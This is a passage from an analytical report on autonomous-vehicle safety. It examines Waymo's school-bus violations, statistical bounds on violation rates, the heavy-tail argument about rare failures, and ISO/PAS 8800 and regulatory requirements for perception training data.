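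NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the rollout does not mean that incidents became more frequent. If NHTSA counted from mid-September 2025, when the faulty release reached most cars, its count would cover two months up to the end of the rollout and about nine months of school after it. The later period would have more incidents even if the rate had fallen by two thirds.

The public numbers are also hard to reconcile. If NHTSA's count includes all 19 early violations in Austin, it must also include at least 20 later ones, but only seven later violations in Austin have known dates. Either there were many more later violations, perhaps in other cities, or NHTSA left out some of the early ones.

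Calculating Waymo's violation rate requires the number of stopped school buses its cars met, which NHTSA requested for each car in its December letter. The district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers who get one citation never get a second. Waymo looks worse by that measure partly because its whole fleet runs the same software and meets far more buses than any one driver. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter for both.

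Suppose a car passes a stopped bus illegally with probability $p$ at each encounter, independently of the others. The probability of no violation in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

So 300 clean encounters support a violation rate below about 1%. A single violation raises the bound by more than half.

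| Encounters | Upper bound with no violation | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Nobody can turn "no citations since March" into such a bound without knowing $n$, but it can be compared with the earlier record. Austin had seven known violations in the 18 weeks from the end of the rollout to 25 March. At that rate, there would have been about eight more in the roughly 20 school weeks between then and early November, and the probability of none would be less than one in a thousand if violations are independent. So if Waymo's statement is complete and its cars still meet as many buses, something has probably improved.

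The improvement may not have come from the software. Waymo may have routed its cars along other streets when buses run, or retrained its remote agents. Citations also cover only the violations that a camera records. Starting the count in March, just after the last known violation, biases the record in Waymo's favor. It would be better to choose the starting date in advance, such as the day of a software release, and restart the count whenever a later release changes how the cars behave around buses.

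### Why 300 passes in a car park are not enough

Waymo could get 300 encounters quickly by driving past the district's seven buses about 43 times each. If the cars obeyed the signals every time, the formula would give the same 1%, but the encounters would not be independent. A car that recognises the lights on one bus will probably recognise them on the next pass as well. If success depended entirely on the bus, the team would have only seven independent observations, and a violation rate of up to 35% would be compatible with a clean record. For a milder dependence, statisticians use

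$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of passes per bus and $\rho$ is the correlation between two passes of the same bus. With $\rho=0.5$, the 300 passes are worth about 14 independent ones, which support only a rate below about 20%.

More buses would solve this problem, but a car park also differs from a street. The software is unlikely to classify the car as blocking a bus that stays parked, so the fault described in the recall report might never occur there. The tests would also leave out other drivers who pass the bus, as four did on 12 January before the Waymo moved, and remote agents who have to answer during a working day. Staged tests are still useful for finding failures, and nobody should first test a new release on a street full of children. To estimate the failure rate on the road, Waymo would have to count encounters on ordinary routes, across many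 buses, districts and kinds of weather.

### Koopman's heavy tail

A successful correction removes one kind of failure. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe. The cycle works well if a few kinds of failure account for most of the total. It may fall short if the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that an enormous number of very rare kinds add up to a large share of all failures.

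Two invented fleets show the difference. Each fails 100 times per million miles, and each developer corrects every kind of failure perfectly the first time it occurs. If kind $i$ occurs $r_i$ times per mile, the expected failure rate after $x$ miles is

$$R(x)=\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_i x}.$$

The first fleet has 100 kinds of failure, each occurring once per million miles. After five million miles, corrections have reduced its total failure rate from 100 to 0.7 per million miles. The second fleet has a million kinds, each occurring once per ten billion miles. After 100 million miles, about what Waymo had driven by July 2025, its developer has corrected roughly 10,000 kinds, and the total rate has fallen only from 100 to 99 per million miles. At two million miles a week, the fleet would take 96 years to drive ten billion miles, and 37% of the original failure rate would remain.

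It is optimistic to assume that corrections work perfectly. In Waymo's case, a software update created the fault, and violations continued after the correction.

However, cars meet stopped school buses every school day, and the violation happened at least 26 times in one city. The case shows that failures involving a common, well-understood hazard can continue after a correction, which is a different problem from the heavy tail of rare events. Two later recalls fit Koopman's argument better. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down without stopping. The other recall concerns cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. But three kinds of failure are far too few to show how many others there are.

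A developer with a full log of failures could use the Good–Turing estimate to find the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind. It is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If a log contains 200 failures and 120 of them are each the only one of their kind, the probability is about 60%. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides failures into kinds, but if it stays high as the vehicles drive more miles, correcting failures one at a time is not working.

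Koopman argues that a car must detect when it meets something unfamiliar and remain safe anyway. The Waymo car on 12 January came close to doing this. It stopped and requested help, and it drove on only because the answer it received was wrong.

### The reply from scale and crash rates

Developers can reasonably object that the invented fleets treat every kind of failure as separate. A rule to stay stopped while the stop arm is out applies to every bus in every city, so one correction can remove thousands of rare variants. An event that occurs once in ten million miles also turns up about every five weeks across Waymo's fleet, and a correction can reach 3,000 cars in under two weeks. Tesla's triggers also rely on the size of its fleet. Waymo used field monitoring, which ISO/PAS 8800 formally requires, to find the first event that it later traced to the August release.

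Simulation shortens the wait further. Engineers can turn one recorded incident into many versions, such as ones with another type of bus, a hidden stop arm or a child running across the road, and test new software on all of them before it is used on the road. However, simulation is better at generating variations of a known failure than at discovering new kinds.

The best reply is that a car can have endless rare faults and still be safer than a human driver if together they cause fewer injuries. Waymo claims its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If the figure is right, it already includes the injuries from every rare fault that has caused one so far, whether or not engineers have identified the fault.

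This is strong evidence about pedestrians in general, but weaker evidence about children at bus stops. An average over all pedestrians can hide a higher risk to these children, just as an overall miss rate can hide a higher miss rate for wheelchair users. A crash rate also leaves out illegal passes in which no child stepped out. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer says that none of the incidents involved a collision and is confident that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. But if the passes are treated as independent, 26 without a collision are compatible with a collision in up to 11% of such passes. Human drivers are not a good standard either, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Checking whether Waymo's confidence or the district's alarm is justified would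 require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter stopped school buses.

While the cause of a failure is unknown, a developer can also restrict the ODD. According to NHTSA, Waymo did this for the construction zones by limiting freeway driving until it had a correction. It kept driving after the school bus failures. The pause that Austin demanded would have stopped service for about eight hours each school day and prevented almost all of these encounters from the first morning, whichever part of the system was at fault.

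## ISO/PAS 8800: dataset defects as a subject of safety analysis

NHTSA's requests to Waymo about the school buses did not directly cover training data. An investigator examining this data could ask for four documents: a description of the dataset's life cycle, evidence from each phase of that cycle, a safety analysis of the dataset, and a specification of what the dataset must contain. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), must produce all four. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in series-production road vehicles.

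PAS stands for "publicly available specification", but ISO sells the 172-page text, and the free preview ends after the contents list and introduction. The details of the data requirements are therefore public mainly through secondary accounts. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, restates them in a worked example. Hawkins, of the University of York, also co-wrote the crossing paper. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026), from the chip maker Qualcomm, lists the properties a dataset should have.

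### Nine properties and a life cycle

According to Hawkins, a developer must define a life cycle for gathering, creating, analysing, checking, managing and maintaining the data. It must be iterative, so that a weakness observed after deployment can lead to a change in the dataset. The developer must also look for insufficiencies in the dataset, find their root causes, and determine whether any could violate a safety requirement on the AI system. The developer must then specify in the dataset requirements how to prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies, and each dataset requirement must trace to a safety requirement.

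The crossing paper derived its data requirements from what the car has to do. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a second source of requirements, an analysis of what could be wrong with the data. Judging by ISO's contents list, this analysis takes up about six of the roughly fifteen pages on the dataset life cycle, more than any other phase.

Abbaspour and colleagues show the life cycle as a V. On the way down, the team writes requirements, designs the dataset and builds it. On the way up, it verifies that the dataset meets the requirements, then validates that the dataset serves its intended use. Maintenance continues while the vehicle is in service. For example, if the requirement is 100,000 labelled pedestrians and the team films all of them between November and March, the dataset passes verification but should fail validation for a car that will also drive in July.

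The nine properties are accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Accuracy covers wrong labels, which Gauerhof's definition of suitable data omits. Completeness and representativeness correspond roughly to the absence of under-sampling. None of the nine is named after unintended correlations, which even representative data can contain. For example, a driving network trained on recordings that matched real traffic perfectly would still learn that stopped cars mostly stay stopped.

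A separate clause on operation covers field data. Its headings run from collecting the data and evaluating the risk to "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". Re-validation and re-approval matter because fine-tuning a network makes earlier proofs or validations of it obsolete (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*).

### From missed stop signs to German street images

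The BSI example concerns a component that detects traffic signs for an automated vehicle on British roads. It starts with the number of stop signs the vehicle is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles. This limit comes from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to other standards. Hawkins does not give its value. He derives three safety requirements from the limit, the frame rate, the decision logic and the braking distance. The component must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, must rarely report a stop sign where there is none, and must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

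A detector can meet the 95% limit and still miss more stop signs than the target it was derived from allows. Suppose a car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss only one. A detector that finds 19 out of every 20 signs in every frame, but never detects the remaining one, meets the limit and misses 25 signs.

The requirement on false detections is misworded. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which, taken literally, permits a false stop sign in 98% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the component must report no stop sign in more than 99% of these frames. A reviewer who checked only that each requirement traces back to another would not notice the error.

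Hawkins then converts the three requirements into one that a machine-learning team can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. He notes that the team has to justify this threshold. That would be hard, because a detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of exactly 0.90. It meets the new requirement but misses twice as many signs as the 95% limit allows.

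A second requirement extends the 0.90 to different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins derives five data requirements from these two. The team checks them on about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign on German roads.

| | What the data must satisfy | Evidence in the example | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1, relevance | Images represent those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution | What "comparable" covers |
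| DR2, relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Staff removed images with other signs | UK signs that Germany lacks |
| DR3, accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained annotators, random checks | How many boxes the staff checked and how many were wrong |
| DR4, balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Staff merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class and removed surplus speed limits | UK signs outside the German classes |
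| DR5, completeness | Samples of each viable combination of the six conditions | An analysis found too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images | How many images show each combination |

The checks find real gaps, such as the shortage of heavy rain. But the team can meet DR2 by deleting images, without adding any British signs. Merging the wildlife warnings is sensible if the car reacts to all of them the same way, although this changes DR4 instead of meeting it.

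DR5 is much more demanding than it looks. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and the other three conditions have three each, which gives $4^3\times 3^3=1{,}728$ combinations. Some combinations are not viable, but if all of them were, covering each one with a single image per class would take 74,304 images for the 43 classes. The entire dataset is smaller than that, and the team sets aside a fifth of it for internal testing. The published table of how the images are distributed has dashes instead of counts.

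The images could also meet all five requirements and still contain an unintended correlation. Germans drive on the right, so most of the signs in the images probably stand on the right of the road. A network trained on these images could learn to be less confident about signs on the left, where most British signs stand.

After training, the team tests many candidate networks and selects one. People not involved in development then create a separate verification dataset, with extra images of difficult conditions such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected network keeps its average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. Hawkins does not say which of the four fog levels this corresponds to. He wants the network to be at least as good as a competent human driver in fog, but reports no test of human drivers. Both the training and the verification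 data contain artificial fog, so a good result may not carry over to real fog.

If the network fails, the team can add data, change the design or agree that the vehicle will operate only up to a certain level of fog. The example covers one pass through this process, and Hawkins says it leaves out some of the specification's requirements. The most relevant omission is the dataset safety analysis, which he lists among the duties, but the example goes straight from the data requirements to the checks.

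### Qualcomm's hazards and its loop back to collection

Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of incomplete data, including too few images of obstacles close to the car and no night images for a car that is supposed to drive at night. Training and test data are not independent when neighbouring video frames end up in both, or when all the data comes from the same streets and weather. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test recordings revisit the same places. When the researchers split the data so that training and test recordings came from different places, the measured performance of mapping networks dropped significantly.

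The paper compares four established methods for finding such hazards, all of which depend on people who know what to look for. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the plan. The word "no", for example, might prompt someone to consider the case of no pedestrians at night. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to possible causes, such as too few examples of pedestrians. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a defect and works forward to its consequences. System-theoretic process analysis is used to find unsafe interactions between parts that may each work as designed.

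Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" that feeds failures from the road back into the data. Engineers identify wrong predictions and wrong labels while the system is in service, send those cases back to annotators, retrain the network on the corrected data and deploy it again. New images are unlabelled when the car records them, so monitors rely on indirect signs, such as falling confidence or inputs that differ from the training data. Labels added later show how well the network did. Like active learning, this monitoring can miss a wheelchair user whom the network confidently ignores. Abbaspour and colleagues cite the nine billion miles of supervised driving that have gone into Tesla's data engine, which shows the size of the loop but not how many failures it has removed.

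The paper gives three sample dataset requirements: at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data, at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation, and no pedestrian more than 70% hidden. Its worked case focuses on the last two and lists invented examples that should pass or fail. A dataset with 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 are annotated, and an example with a pedestrian who is 70.1% hidden also fails. These examples are useful for testing whether the checking software works, but they don't measure the quality of any real dataset.

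The paper says reviewers make sure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but it shows no calculation. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 images could be less than six minutes of video from one street. The limit on occlusion is worse, because a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass. The limit also excludes a pedestrian almost hidden by a parked van, whom a car in city traffic has to expect. Such a limit may make sense if another sensor backs up the network, but the paper does not give that reason.

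The authors also consider shadows that a network mistakes for obstacles. They propose generating difficult shadow scenes and adding them to the test data, which they say provides "objective evidence" that the system meets its safety requirements. Adding the scenes would provide that evidence only if the system passed the enlarged test, and they report no such test.

Qualcomm's framework is therefore a process without measured results. The paper includes no network trained under the framework, no comparison of miss rates with and without it, and no failure traced from the road through the loop. The closest it comes to a finding is a review of the published documentation for KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. The review found explicit evidence of correctness and traceability, but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness. None of the three datasets explicitly documents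 independence. A team that trains on public data would have to establish these properties itself, as the audit of JAAD did for some of them.

### One defect in a failure analysis

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, offer a form for this work. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They borrow the process FMEA that car makers use to find faults in manufacturing, and treat machine learning as a production line with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed network. For each step, their template lists ways to fail, likely causes and known countermeasures. A row for the winter footage might look like this:

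| Step | Defect | Cause | Effect | Detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Too few pedestrians with bare legs | All filming took place between November and March | The network misses people in shorts, and the car does not brake | Count recordings by month; measure the miss rate on footage from July | Film in summer, retrain, repeat the tests for all classes |

The written list for the crossing detector would not have included shorts, but counting recordings by month would reveal the gap even if nobody had thought of them. This is an advantage of examining how a team collected its data as well as what the images show. Torc's template already includes changing seasons as a reason data becomes outdated.

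The team also rates each row for severity, how often the defect occurs and how hard it is to detect, usually on scales from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. If the winter footage is rated 10, 6 and 7, the number is 420. Adding a monthly count of images might lower the detection rating from 7 to 2 and the number to 120, although the training data would still contain no summer images. Only filming in summer would fix the defect, and the form doesn't show how many images that would take.

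Unintended correlations are harder to enter in an FMEA form. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that an FMEA can miss interactions between failures. For example, a dataset may contain plenty of pedestrians and pavements, so neither is entered as a defect, even though nearly every upright object on those pavements is a person.

Schmitt and colleagues describe the method as one part of a safety case and leave a proof of concept to future work. They still claim it can address "many if not all" of the activities in the main standards. Even if this is true, it is not evidence that a network developed this way makes fewer errors.

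### What conformity proves

A team that conforms to ISO/PAS 8800 can show that it looked for dataset defects, recorded what it found and linked its countermeasures to safety requirements. Outsiders can then question its choices. But it is far easier for an auditor to confirm that an analysis exists than that it is complete. Every non-pedestrian object in SMIRK's development data was a cylinder, even though its developers followed a published method and documented their work well, and an independent team verified the result.

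The specification does not set the amount of data either. ISO says in the introduction that it is not possible to give detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low residual risk, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. One team might justify 1,000 images of cyclists in fog and another 100,000, and both could conform. The survey by Ullrich and colleagues gives a more basic reason why no committee could set the number today. It finds that it is still unclear how biases, shifts in the data or poor data quality specifically affect safety. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems at this stage.

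Conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 also does not establish how often the vehicle will fail on the road. A complete and correctly labelled dataset does not show what the network learned from it or how the rest of the car handles the network's errors. Measuring the failure rate requires tests on independent data and then driving, with enough encounters of each relevant kind.

Defenders of the specification can reply that data evidence would be used alongside test results, redundant sensors and monitoring in the field. ISO presents the specification as support for an assurance argument about a particular project, and its contents list includes sections on categories of evidence and on combining quantitative targets with qualitative arguments. In the BSI example, several information channels run in parallel, the software can reject images that are too dark or noisy, and the vehicle can use its GPS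 position to judge whether a stop sign is likely.

This is a good reply, provided that the parts of the argument do not share a weakness. Let the camera network miss 2% of pedestrians and a second sensor channel 5%. If the misses are independent, both channels miss

$$0.02\times 0.05=0.1\%$$

of pedestrians. But if the second channel misses 40% of the people whom the camera misses, perhaps because both do badly in heavy rain, the joint rate is 0.8%, eight times as high. A safety case therefore needs the second channel's miss rate *among the camera's misses*. Documentation of the data can help here by showing that both networks learned from the same winter recordings. SMIRK's run-time monitor, trained on the same three adults as the detector, would have been easy to question on these grounds.

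The documents can also speed up the response to a failure. After an incident, a team can check whether its analysis listed the defect, whether it applied the countermeasure, and which other networks used the same data. If the defect was not listed, the team can add it for the next project. Schmitt and colleagues propose using their template this way but report no case of anyone doing so.

### Legal duties in late 2026

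Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to use suitable data. For high-risk AI systems that learn from data, it requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also assess the quantity and suitability of the data, look for gaps, and examine it for biases that could affect health and safety.

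Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to AI in type-approved vehicles. EU law on vehicle approval is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts AI systems related to Section B products from most of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 2(2). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). Under the amended text, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply to these systems, plus three articles on regulatory sandboxes under certain conditions.

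Article 10 can still affect vehicles indirectly. Some of Articles 102 to 112 amend the vehicle laws to make the European Commission take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Until such rules exist, a car maker has no duty under Article 10 to show that its pedestrian detector was trained on representative data.

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. One regulation is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a parallel technical regulation is for countries including the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website on vehicle regulation, lists the first as number 185. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM's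 *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date about a month after adoption.

Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the technical regulation, *ADS* (2026), they must also submit a safety case. According to WAM, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft prescribed no single performance metric.

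The published summaries mention no separate requirement on training data. The draft does seem to address AI in some form, because two industry associations submitted a paper in December 2025 to clarify its statement on the use of AI (CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025)). More detail on acceptable evidence may come from a guidance document, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which was due before the UN working party in September 2026. A manufacturer whose safety case relies on a learned perception component would presumably have to defend its training data in that safety case, and could submit its ISO/PAS 8800 documents as evidence.
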